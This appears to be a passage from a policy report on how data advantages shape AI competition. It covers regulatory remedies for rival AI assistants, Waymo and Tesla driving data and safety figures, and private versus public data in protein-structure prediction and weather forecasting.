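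Competitors have the opposite worry about certification. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that the five features are roughly the ones a competing assistant most needs, and that Google or a body it approves will decide who gets them. One criterion is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard to test objectively. Google can also suspend an assistant on consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. The commentary contrasts Google's role with an earlier decision on Apple, in which the Commission said a gatekeeper should not choose who benefits from such access.

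Google's discretion has some limits. It must publish draft criteria by 1 February 2027 for others to comment on, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. But a competitor that was unfairly refused would still lose users and feedback while it appealed, and Google appoints the body that hears appeals.

### UK choice screens and the US ban on exclusive deals

The UK plan covers the default search service in Chrome and on Android. The CMA wants Google to show people a list of search providers when they set up a new Android device or install Chrome, and they could not skip this step. They would also get a yearly reminder, which they could skip. AI assistants could appear on the list if they meet requirements for general search, technical quality and security. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports the responses the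 CMA published on 26 October.

Google says assistants fall outside the search market in which the CMA gave it special duties. It also says assistants could push smaller search engines off the list and send fewer readers to publishers. But Google's own AI Overviews raise the same concern about publishers, and people who want an assistant may not want a smaller search engine.

OpenAI wants assistants on the list, but objects to Google deciding which of its own competitors qualify. DuckDuckGo objects to how the CMA would fill the 12 visible places if more than 12 providers qualified. Five would go to the most popular providers and seven to others chosen at random. For the first six months, popularity would be measured by downloads from Google's app store, but DuckDuckGo argues that people download a large AI app for many reasons besides search.

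A place in the top five matters. DuckDuckGo says people in France chose it three times as often once it had one. If 20 providers qualified in the UK, each of the 15 outside the top five would have a 7 in 15 chance of appearing on a given screen, although users could open the full list. A popular assistant would always appear, gain more users and improve more from their search data. The rule for filling the list could therefore strengthen a data network effect among Google's competitors.

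A choice screen may not get many people to switch to a product they don't know. Hardly any of the Google users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment switched to Bing when they were simply asked to choose. Most people already know ChatGPT, so it may gain more from the screen than a small search engine would. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026 whether to go ahead with it.

The US judgment against Google restricts its contracts rather than requiring choice screens. Google may not make deals that stop a phone maker from carrying other AI assistants alongside Gemini, or make a licence for its app store depend on installing Gemini. It can still pay for Gemini's placement, so a small company may be free to compete for placement but unable to afford it.

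| Measure | What it opens to other assistants | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU order on WhatsApp | Free access to the business interface | Compliance unconfirmed |
| EU decision on Android | 11 features that Gemini can use | Most due by August 2027; Google has appealed |
| UK choice screens | A place on the list of default search services | Proposal only |
| US ban on exclusive deals | Space on phones that carry Gemini | Under appeal |

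### New data but no old data

These measures give a competitor a chance to win users, whose conversations, corrections and accepted suggestions then go to its own systems. They do not give it any of the data that Google or Meta already holds. One advantage over the search-data orders is that the new records show how people react to the competitor's own product. The competitor also needs no anonymisation filter or delivery schedule, although it still needs a legal basis for training on what its users tell it.

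While Meta kept other chatbots out of WhatsApp, they missed the data they would have gathered there. The more slowly data ages, the longer that loss will matter.

Rival assistants may find it harder to recover lost users than lost data. A person who got used to Meta AI in January may not look for another assistant in June, especially if Meta AI has remembered useful facts about them. The Commission's case for acting quickly is therefore easier to defend on the basis of users' habits than of lost training data. Neither the Commission nor the Italian authority has published a measurement of that data loss.

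### ChatGPT's growth without a phone platform

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a website, and later as an ordinary app. OpenAI had no phone operating system, messaging service or widely used browser, yet two years later ChatGPT was far ahead of Gemini in the US. Controlling Android had not been enough for Google to collect the most conversations. This supports Meta's argument that chatbot makers can reach people without WhatsApp.

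ChatGPT had unusual advantages, however. It was new and famous, and at first neither Google nor Meta offered a similar assistant. A company that starts today has to draw people away from assistants they already use. OpenAI also had billions of dollars from Microsoft to pay for free use, while the makers of Luzia and Poke have no comparable funding. Even OpenAI relied on other companies to reach phone users, because it distributes its apps through Apple's and Google's app stores.

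Gemini has since gained a very large audience too. Its place on Android phones and in Google's other products probably helped, but its models also improved, and user totals do not show how much each contributed.

ChatGPT grew mainly by answering typed questions, which an ordinary app or website can do as well as an assistant built into the phone. But Android largely reserves the ability to carry out tasks in other apps, such as ordering groceries, for Gemini. Until Google opens this screen automation to rivals, it can learn from failed orders and users' corrections on hundreds of millions of phones, while OpenAI has to learn the same skill elsewhere.

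## Driving data: Waymo and Tesla

Cars with cameras collect data about the road and the person using them. Tesla, the carmaker run by Elon Musk, can collect this data from millions of customers' cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates a few thousand driverless taxis (robotaxis) with a wider range of sensors. Tesla's customers drive almost 150 times as many miles as Waymo's taxis, but Waymo was the first of the two to run a large driverless service.

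### How a fleet finds useful moments

A car's cameras record far more video than a company can upload, store or label, so engineers write rules, called triggers, for which moments a car saves. If a carmaker's software often fails to recognise a ladder lying in the road, the engineers can send its cars a trigger that saves ten seconds of video whenever the driver brakes or swerves near a long, thin object.

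The cars upload these clips, and people or a large AI model label the ladders. The model can use the end of a clip, where the ladder is close and easy to recognise, to label the earlier frames, where it is only a few pixels wide. The engineers retrain the driving software on the clips and test it in simulation, on ladders and on situations it already handled well. If it passes, they send it to the cars as an update and look for its next weakness.

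In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the company's effort to have its cars judge distance and speed from cameras, without radar. Its engineers wrote 221 triggers, including one for moments when the cameras and radar disagreed, and used them to gather a million ten-second clips. Over seven rounds, they ran the new software on customers' cars in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions but does not control the car.

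Tesla's customers also supply feedback data when they use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. A driver who takes over may be rejecting what the software did, much as a programmer rejects one of Cursor's edits. This signal can mislead too, because drivers also take over for other reasons, such as to stop for coffee.

### Why most miles add little

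Most driving is uneventful, and another hour on a clear motorway adds almost nothing new to a model's training data. A large fleet is useful mainly because it records more rare events.

Tesla says its US customers have over three million cars and manually drive them more than 30 billion miles a year, or about 82 million a day. Waymo's taxis averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. The table shows how long each fleet would take to encounter 1,000 examples of an event at those rates.

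| The event happens once every | Tesla's US customers | Waymo's taxis |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | About a day | 6 months |
| 10 million miles | 4 months | 49 years |
| 1 billion miles | 33 years | 4,900 years |

Tesla's advantage is greatest in the middle row, because both companies can collect the more common events, and 1,000 examples of the rarest would take either of them too long to collect. The table's figures hold only if the cars save every example, but a trigger can miss an event the software does not recognise.

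### Waymo's study of data and compute

Waymo has measured how its software improves with more data and computing power. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles, all by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model was given five seconds of traffic and had to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the recording shows where everyone went.

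Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes, using seven compute budgets. Prediction error fell as the budget grew, along a curve that flattened towards a floor, like the one in the earlier model of error and data. They also had the models drive in simulation and counted a failure when a model caused a collision or travelled much more or less far than the human driver had. These failures fell similarly. The paper presents both declines as fitted curves and gives no overall percentage.

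They also worked out how best to divide a compute budget C between a larger model and more training examples:

best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and learns from about 2.8 times as many examples. A company that buys more chips needs more data to make full use of them, though not in the same proportion.

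Driving models also need more data for their size than language models do. At the same compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and was trained on more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data must include a lot of ordinary driving to capture enough unusual situations.

They also suspect that the curve flattened partly because their dataset was limited. Other possible reasons are that the training examples overlapped, the models received only a simplified description of each scene, and people are partly unpredictable. The study therefore gives some reason to think data was scarcer than compute, but doesn't prove it.

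By the spring of 2026, Waymo's taxis were covering 5.6 million miles every ten days. But Baniodeh and colleagues used only human driving. A model trained on the taxis' own driving would partly learn to copy an earlier version of itself. Good human driving in difficult situations is harder to get than taxi miles. Tesla can record much more of it than Waymo can, but it has to separate its customers' good driving from their bad driving.

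A company with a small fleet can also learn from the drivers around its cars. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles driven by Waymo's own staff. A taxi in heavy traffic can record many cars at once. But all these observations came from Waymo's sensors, so footage from other vehicles may be less useful per mile.

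### Fleets, miles and cities in 2026

The two companies publish different figures for different periods.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | About 4,000 (October) | More than 1,300 (December) |
| Weekly miles with no human driver or monitor | 3.90 million (April–June average) | 558,000 (best week, to 18 October) |
| Total miles in its safety data | 271.3 million (to June) | 3.1 million (to 18 October) |
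| Area served | 15 US metropolitan areas (October) | Seven cities (October) |

The Waymo fleet figure comes from Dimauro (2026), *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, which reports that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. The count of areas it serves comes from Herger (2026), *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. Waymo's "rider-only" miles include miles with nobody in the car. In California, nearly half of its miles carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Empty taxis still collect data about the road. The five areas that Waymo lists account for all 271.3 million miles, so the total appears to leave out its newer cities.

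The figure of 3.1 million miles for Tesla comes from its first robotaxi safety report, as summarised in an automatically written DoNews brief, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). On 2 December Tesla announced a much higher total, 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included rides with a human supervisor.

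Vehicle registrations can also overstate how many cars are in service, because a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

From April to June, Waymo averaged seven times as many driverless miles a week across all cities as Tesla drove in its best week. Musk said the race "was never a real contest" after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, against Waymo's 406,000. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that he compared Tesla's best week, in October, with Waymo's weekly average for April to June.

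### Safety results

Through June 2026, Waymo's taxis had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 on similar streets in the same cities, so its rate was 82% lower. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

Waymo did this calculation itself, and the human figure includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body funded by insurers, also found a lower rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Quartz (2026) cautions that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has already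 mapped.

Tesla's safety report lists no injuries and no airbag deployments over its robotaxis' 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have about nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance. This is good evidence that its robotaxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers, if the estimate fits the streets they use. It does not show that they are safer than Waymo's, because a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would average about two injury crashes over the same distance and have a one in eight chance of having none. The record is also too short to show much about serious injuries. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate they would have about an even chance of having none in 3.1 million miles.

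Minor crashes need to be considered separately from serious ones. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. These crashes may not have injured anyone, since US rules require companies to report even contact that causes slight damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by more than 1 mph.

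Tesla's results for its customers' cars measure something different, the combined performance of the software and a human driver. O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, reports Tesla's claim of about 5 million miles between major collisions with FSD in use. During those miles, a human was watching the road and could correct the software.

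### What the comparison says about quantity

Waymo reached large-scale driverless service before Tesla, even though Tesla had data from more miles of driving. A huge supply of ordinary driving data was therefore not enough, but several other differences between the companies could explain Waymo's lead.

Waymo's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several kinds of sensor "indispensable". Tesla relies on cameras, which are cheap enough to put in every car it sells. A camera-only system must learn to estimate distances that lidar measures directly, so it may need more data to do the same job.

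Maps make Waymo's task easier, but the company has to make them for each new city. Waymo serves busy city centres, while several of Tesla's newer service areas were in quieter neighbourhoods, according to Reuters, as quoted by Live in the Future. The companies may also differ in caution. A company that waits longer before removing its safety monitors will have fewer driverless miles and probably fewer crashes, even if both companies' software is equally good.

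Waymo also had much more time, because it started as a Google project in 2009. Kothari reports that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, whereas Tesla announced 10 million within 18 months of its first robotaxi rides. Tesla's store of customer data may have helped it grow faster, but Tesla also started with better chips and algorithms than Waymo had in its early years.

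Waymo argues that customer cars collect the wrong kind of experience. It calls turning a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. When a person brakes early and prevents an accident, the car can't record what the software would have done next. Tesla can estimate that in simulation, while a driverless taxi has to handle the situation itself.

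A fair test would give the same car and software different amounts of data. Waymo's study comes closest, but it covers only prediction and planning, in simulation, and its main results come from increasing data, model size and compute together.

### Simulation, open data and shared suppliers

A company with few cars can partly make up for its lack of recordings of rare events by simulating them. From one real recording of a ladder in the road, engineers can generate versions at night, in rain or with a cyclist alongside. According to Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), a single foundation model underlies Waymo's driver, its simulator and the "critic" that judges the driving. The simulator that Waymo announced in February 2026 also builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of video, so it can create scenes that no Waymo car has recorded,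 such as a tornado.

Simulation lets developers use computing power in place of some driving data, which favours a company with Alphabet's resources. But it still depends on real measurements. If no car has recorded how a dust storm affects lidar, engineers cannot easily check whether a simulated storm is accurate.

Newcomers can also use open datasets. Waymo has released about 570 hours of recorded traffic movements for research, and in 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia released about 1,700 hours of driving from 25 countries. These are enough to develop and compare methods, but Waymo used almost 800 times as much data in its scaling study as its public dataset contains. Waymo's licence also forbids commercial use.

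Suppliers can pool data from several carmakers. Mobileye, whose driver-assistance systems many brands use, collects compact descriptions (about 10 kilobytes per kilometre) of lanes, signs and other road features and combines them into maps. A carmaker with few cars on the road benefits from the data its competitors' cars collect. But Mobileye controls the pool, so the data network effect may strengthen Mobileye instead of any one carmaker. These descriptions also cannot replace video of an unusual accident.

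### What the EU Data Act opens

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products, such as cars, tractors and household appliances, a right to the data those products generate. Users may own, rent or lease the product. The manufacturer must provide the data free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time. Products put on the market since 12 September 2026 must also make the data directly accessible by design, where relevant and feasible.

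Users can have the data sent to a third party, such as an independent garage or an insurer. The manufacturer may charge a business reasonable compensation for the data, but can charge a small or medium-sized firm no more than the cost of supplying it. This could help a garage find out why a battery loses charge.

The Act does much less for a company that wants to train a driving system. It covers only "readily available" data, which the manufacturer already obtains or could obtain without disproportionate effort. This includes data about a product's surroundings, but a car deletes most of its video soon after recording it, and the manufacturer has no duty to save more. The Act also excludes information that a company derives from raw data through substantial work, so a competitor has no right to Tesla's trained models and probably none to the labels Tesla's software adds to a clip.

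The most direct obstacle is a ban on using the data to develop a competing connected product. A carmaker could not use Tesla's data to build a rival car. A firm that sells only driving software might argue that it makes no such product, but that argument would be weaker if it supplied the software to Tesla's competitors. Companies designated as gatekeepers under the DMA cannot receive data through this third-party right. Alphabet is a gatekeeper, so Waymo is probably excluded, but Tesla is not a gatekeeper and could ask owners of other brands' cars to share their data.

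Manufacturers can also refuse to disclose trade secrets in exceptional cases, if disclosure would very probably cause serious economic damage, and can restrict data whose release would endanger the product's security and people's safety. The duty to share data does not cover small manufacturers or most data from prototypes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stronger protection for trade secrets that might reach countries with weak laws. It is unconfirmed whether the proposal has been adopted.

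Even without these limits, a rival would have to persuade owners one by one. If 100,000 owners agreed and each drove 8,000 miles a year, together they would meet an event that happens once every 10 million miles about 80 times a year. The rival would receive only the clips the carmaker had chosen to save, and it could not send its own triggers to the cars. The Act gives access to even less of a robotaxi fleet's data, because the operator usually owns the cars and a passenger probably counts as buying a ride rather than renting the car.

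### Limits on taking vehicle data abroad

National rules can also stop a company from combining the data it already holds. Since October 2021, China has treated some vehicle data as "important", including information about sensitive sites and outside video that shows faces or number plates. Companies must store this data in China and pass a government security assessment before they send it abroad. A US rule issued in January 2025 bans the sale of cars with automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year.

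Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla export training video and the United States would not let it train its models in China. Tesla instead used publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets and signs, although its customers were driving on those streets every day.

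## Scientific data: drug companies' protein structures and public weather records

Tesla's customers record the road as they drive, but a laboratory has to measure a protein's shape deliberately, and somebody has to pay for the work. In drug discovery, companies paid for many of the measurements that AI developers now want most, and they keep the results secret. Governments paid for most of the measurements used in weather forecasting, which are open to anyone.

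### How a public archive made AlphaFold possible

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To find the shape, researchers often grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out from the scattered rays where the atoms are. This process can take months. Since 1971 researchers have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive. Most scientific journals require this before publishing a new structure. The archive's US operator assumes an average cost of about $100,000 per structure, so replacing its 240,000 structures would cost about $24 billion.

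DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaFold 2 to predict a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. It used about 170,000 public structures and public sequence databases, so it did not have to measure the structures itself. In a blind test in 2020, the model predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

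Others could learn from the same archive. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University co-founded OpenFold, a project to build an open version of AlphaFold. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies helped pay for OpenFold's computing power because they did not want to depend on Google. OpenFold publishes its models with their code and training data, so a newcomer can start from them.

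### Why predicting how drugs bind is harder

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein and change what it does. Chemists therefore want to know how a drug and a protein sit together. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts both at once, which researchers call co-folding. They usually count a prediction as correct if the drug's atoms are within 2 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions, using this average:

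RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

Here d₁ to d_N are the errors for the drug's N atoms, and RMSD stands for root-mean-square deviation. Two ångströms is slightly longer than a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 is correct 80.5% of the time on PoseBusters, a public test. The paper also discusses doubts about whether such results carry over to real drug projects. A test can be too easy if the training data contains examples similar to those in the test.

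Only about 10,600 structures in the PDB, or 4%, contain an approved drug or one in development, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have many more such structures, because their chemists measure how one candidate binds before designing the next. The companies do not publish these structures while a rival could use them to copy a project. John Karanicolas of the drug company AbbVie told *Nature*, in an article excerpted by Human Progress, that companies have exactly the data the PDB lacks.

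### How five companies trained one model

Apheris sells software that lets companies train a model together without showing one another their data. It runs the AISB Network, a consortium of nine drug companies. Five of them, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, used 20,167 private structures to fine-tune OpenFold3, OpenFold's co-folding model. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda were the last to join, in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025).

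They used federated training, in which the model is sent to where the data is held. Each company received a copy of OpenFold3 and trained it on its own structures, inside its own computer systems. After every ten training steps, each company sent the changes in its model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, to a central system. That system combined the five sets of changes and sent back the updated model for the next round.

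The simplest way to combine the changes is to average them. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and the five companies' training changes it by +0.04, +0.02, 0, −0.01 and +0.05. The average change is +0.02, so every company starts the next round with 0.52. Before the companies began, Apheris tested this method and another that needs less frequent communication.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains what made the project difficult. The companies had recorded their structures differently, so they first had to agree on a format and quality standards without seeing one another's files. They then trained for almost a month on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 16 at each company. Every round had to wait for the slowest company, so if one took 24 seconds longer than the rest, 100 rounds took 40 minutes longer.

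Changes to a model can reveal something about the data used to make them, so keeping the files in-house does not guarantee secrecy. Apheris says it attacks the trained models to check whether they leak confidential information. A drug company still has to trust those tests, since a competitor will own a copy of the finished model.

### How much the private structures helped

The companies tested the models on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. The table combines figures from Apheris and its *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*. The last column shows how often a model scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for reproducing the distances between the drug's atoms and the protein's.

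| Model | Drug in the correct position | Accurate contact between drug and protein |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the private data | 28.9% | 35.6% |
| Average public model | 32.2% | 38.4% |
| Best public model tested | About 37% | About 41% |
| OpenFold3 after federated training | 46.8% | 52.1% |

This is a large gain, about 190 more correct positions among the 1,056 structures, but the model still put the drug in the wrong place more than half of the time. Public models did far worse on these structures than on PoseBusters, which supports the companies' view that public tests make the problem look nearly solved.

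Apheris says the private structures roughly tripled the amount of drug-relevant data. With three times the data, the share of wrong positions fell from 71.1% to 53.2%, which gives an α of about 0.26 in the earlier model of error and data with the floor set to zero. But the private structures also resembled the test cases more closely than the public ones did, because the same five companies supplied both. Although the companies tried to keep overlapping examples out of the test, a sixth company working on different proteins might gain less.

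The comparison with public models also does not separate the benefit of using private data from the benefit of sharing it. AbbVie could have fine-tuned OpenFold3 on its own structures and kept the model to itself. Apheris reports that the shared model beat every model trained on one company's data, but the results above do not include the margin, which matters most to a company deciding whether to join.

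An earlier project, MELLODDY, gives reason for caution. Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies used federated training on 2.6 billion measurements of how compounds behaved in laboratory tests. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the resulting models were modestly better than the companies' own, closing 4% of the gap to a perfect score on one measure and 2% on another. Closing 4% of the gap would raise a score of 0.70 out of 1 to only 0.712.

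MELLODDY's benefits were also unequal. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, as saying that companies that contributed a lot of data got little out, and that those that contributed little got more. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern. The company with the most data has the least to gain from joining a pool and would help its competitors most by doing so, so a voluntary pool may lack the data that would improve it most.

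Better predicted structures may also matter less to drug discovery than the table suggests. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, searches using AlphaFold 2's predicted shapes and searches using measured ones found new drug-like molecules of similar quality and in similar numbers, even though the predicted shapes had done worse in tests on known drugs. Aled Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, told Amsen that AI might cut the first year of a 10- to 20-year process to six months.

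### Who gets the improved model

AlQuraishi's team helped with the federated training, and Amsen wrote in April 2026 that it would improve the public OpenFold3 for everyone. But Apheris says the trained parameters belong to the companies that took part, and *Nature* had earlier reported no plans to release the model beyond the members. The companies therefore support an open model that anyone can use, then train their own version on private data. This protects them from depending on Google but doesn't help a start-up that has no structures to contribute.

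The network's next project covers how tightly drugs bind as well as where. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson will contribute structures, measurements of binding strength and results from mass screening of compounds.

Smaller companies can also use some of Eli Lilly's models through a service called TuneLab, and in return Lilly can train the models on their data. This could create a data network effect, but Lilly chooses who takes part. More than 600 companies applied when TuneLab opened in 2025, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted only about 50.

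A better algorithm can also make up for some missing data. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, announced IsoDDE, a closed system, in February 2026. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that IsoDDE's success with molecules very different from its training data "suggests that they must've done something pretty novel". Five months later, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reported that OpenDDE, an open-weight model with public training code, had matched IsoDDE's accuracy in co-folding. Competitors may therefore find it easier to match a secret design than a secret collection of measurements. The most useful test would be to run OpenDDE on the consortium's 1,056 private structures.

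### Laboratories that run themselves

A company without an archive can try to produce its own data quickly. Lila Sciences, founded in 2023, is building laboratories where robots carry out experiments that its AI models design. The models learn from the results and choose the next experiments. Each use of the models creates new data, much as Cursor's suggestions do, but Lila has to pay for chemicals and machine time, whereas Cursor earns money from the customers whose use produces its data.

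These laboratories also record failures. Periodic Labs, which is building similar ones for materials such as superconductors, calls negative results valuable and "seldom published" in an announcement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025). If chemists test 200 variants of a compound and publish only the three that bind, a model trained on their paper gets no data on the 197 that failed.

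Lila said its first site had already run hundreds of thousands of experiments, according to BiopharmaTrend, which put the company's total funding at nearly $450 million after a 2025 investment round. A CNBC profile republished by Lila Sciences (2026) describes the company's results, which include new antibodies, as an early proof of concept. This work shows that robots can produce large amounts of data and that the system can find new molecules. Lila would have to compare its models with the same models trained only on public data to show that its own data give it a lead.

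### How public records opened weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have much more public data to start from. Satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations measure the atmosphere every day, but they leave gaps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), funded mainly by European governments, combines past readings with a physics-based model to estimate the weather worldwide for every hour since 1940. Anyone can download this record, called ERA5, and use it commercially.

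To train a typical AI weather model, engineers give it the state of the atmosphere at one time and have it predict the state six hours later. They compare the prediction with ERA5 and adjust the model. To forecast ten days ahead, the finished model makes 40 predictions in a row, each starting from the one before. This takes minutes or less on one or a few chips, while a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

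Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Huawei trained their weather models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, on the same 39 years of ERA5 data. Nvidia and ECMWF also trained models on ERA5. After DeepMind released GraphCast, the US weather agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), retrained it on NOAA's own records and put the result into daily use in December 2025. None of these organisations needed existing users to build a good forecast.

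In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam and colleagues at DeepMind compared their AI model, GraphCast, with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them. ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, has run daily since February 2025, and the centre reports that it outperforms physics-based forecasts by up to 20% on some measures.

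The 2025 Atlantic hurricane season tested models on storms they could not have seen in training. In a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, five-day forecasts from a newer DeepMind model misplaced storms by about 165 nautical miles on average, compared with about 360 for NOAA's main physics-based model. Few storms in one season last long enough to test a five-day forecast, and NOAA's model did unusually badly that year. AI models also share weaknesses. NOAA said the first version of its own AI model predicted the strength of tropical storms less accurately than its physics-based model did.

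### Why AI forecasts still need public agencies

However well a weather model is trained, it needs an estimate of current conditions to make a forecast. ECMWF and NOAA produce these estimates several times a day through data assimilation, which corrects a physics-based forecast from a few hours earlier with millions of new observations. GraphCast starts from two of these estimates, six hours apart, and would have nothing current to start from if the agencies stopped producing them.

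ECMWF has made this dependence cheaper. On 1 October 2025 it opened its entire catalogue of real-time forecast data, much of which it had previously charged for, under a licence that allows commercial use. Companies still pay if they want ECMWF to deliver large amounts quickly, so a firm with more money can get more detail sooner than a start-up that relies on the free basic supply.

Some researchers are trying to do without the agencies' estimates. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen et al., 2025) describes Aardvark, a model that makes forecasts directly from observations. It beat NOAA's main physics-based model on many variables, though on a coarse grid. Aardvark could replace an expensive calculation, but it was still trained on ERA5, and most of its observations come from satellites and other instruments that governments pay for.

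Private companies can also collect their own weather data. The US company WindBorne flies its own weather balloons, sells the readings to NOAA and uses them in its AI forecasts. If public observation shrinks, such companies will have a larger advantage. In 2025 the US National Weather Service reduced balloon launches at several sites because it was short of staff.

### What makes the two fields so different

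| | How drugs bind to proteins | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for most of the useful measurements | Drug companies | Governments |
| Does using the model create new data? | Only if a laboratory tests the prediction | No, public instruments record what happened |
| How quickly does the data age? | Hardly at all | Within hours for starting conditions, slowly for the archive |

A weather forecaster learns almost nothing about tomorrow's rain from having more users. Public instruments record whether it rained, and every competitor can check its forecasts against the same readings. But a drug company that tests a predicted molecule gets a result that nobody else sees. That advantage comes from running the laboratory, so a chatbot maker, even one with many more users, could not gain it by getting chemists to ask more questions.

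A protein structure measured in 1995 is still useful for training. In the earlier model, δ is therefore close to zero, so a company's stock of structures keeps growing and a newcomer may need decades of experiments to match it. A single release of old structures would also be permanently valuable, whereas a single release of Google's search logs would soon lose much of its value.

Drug companies can legally keep their protein structures secret, so a court cannot order them to share data as it can order Google, which broke the law. They would have to be persuaded or paid. They have less reason for secrecy once they have abandoned a project or published a patent on the compound, and a government or charity could pay them to prepare those older structures for release. The companies would lose little, and the data would be nearly as useful as new measurements of the same kind.

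### Public data programmes and the Genesis Mission

Governments can also pay for new measurements. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca told Amsen that companies might do better to generate public data together than to attempt more complex federated training. The data they already hold cover only some kinds of molecules. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium. The project is testing how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and publishing the results.

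OpenBind is led by the UK's Diamond Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. It hopes that it and other facilities will eventually measure half a million structures of proteins bound to small molecules. The UK government promised OpenBind up to £8 million in 2025. At $100,000 per structure, the full plan would cost $50 billion, so it depends on automation and on testing many molecules with the same protein, which is much cheaper than starting with a new one.

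Open data can narrow the gap between large and small companies, even though they help both. Suppose a drug company has 5,000 private structures in addition to the 10,600 relevant ones in the PDB. It has 47% more structures than a start-up that relies on the PDB alone. If OpenBind added half a million, the company would have only 1% more, although its own structures might still be better suited to its projects.

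The US Genesis Mission takes a less open approach. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to connect its supercomputers, the federal government's scientific datasets and automated laboratories in one platform, then use that platform to train scientific AI models. The department runs 17 national laboratories, whose experiments have produced data that few outsiders have used.

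Anyone can download the PDB, but companies and universities will need approval to use restricted parts of the Genesis platform. The order calls for vetting of outside users, security rules and standard agreements on data, models and the ownership of discoveries. Some restrictions are hard to avoid because the laboratories also work on nuclear weapons and the platform may include companies' private data. But the restrictions favour organisations with lawyers, security staff and existing government contacts. If the department approves mainly large AI companies, public measurements could increase their lead.

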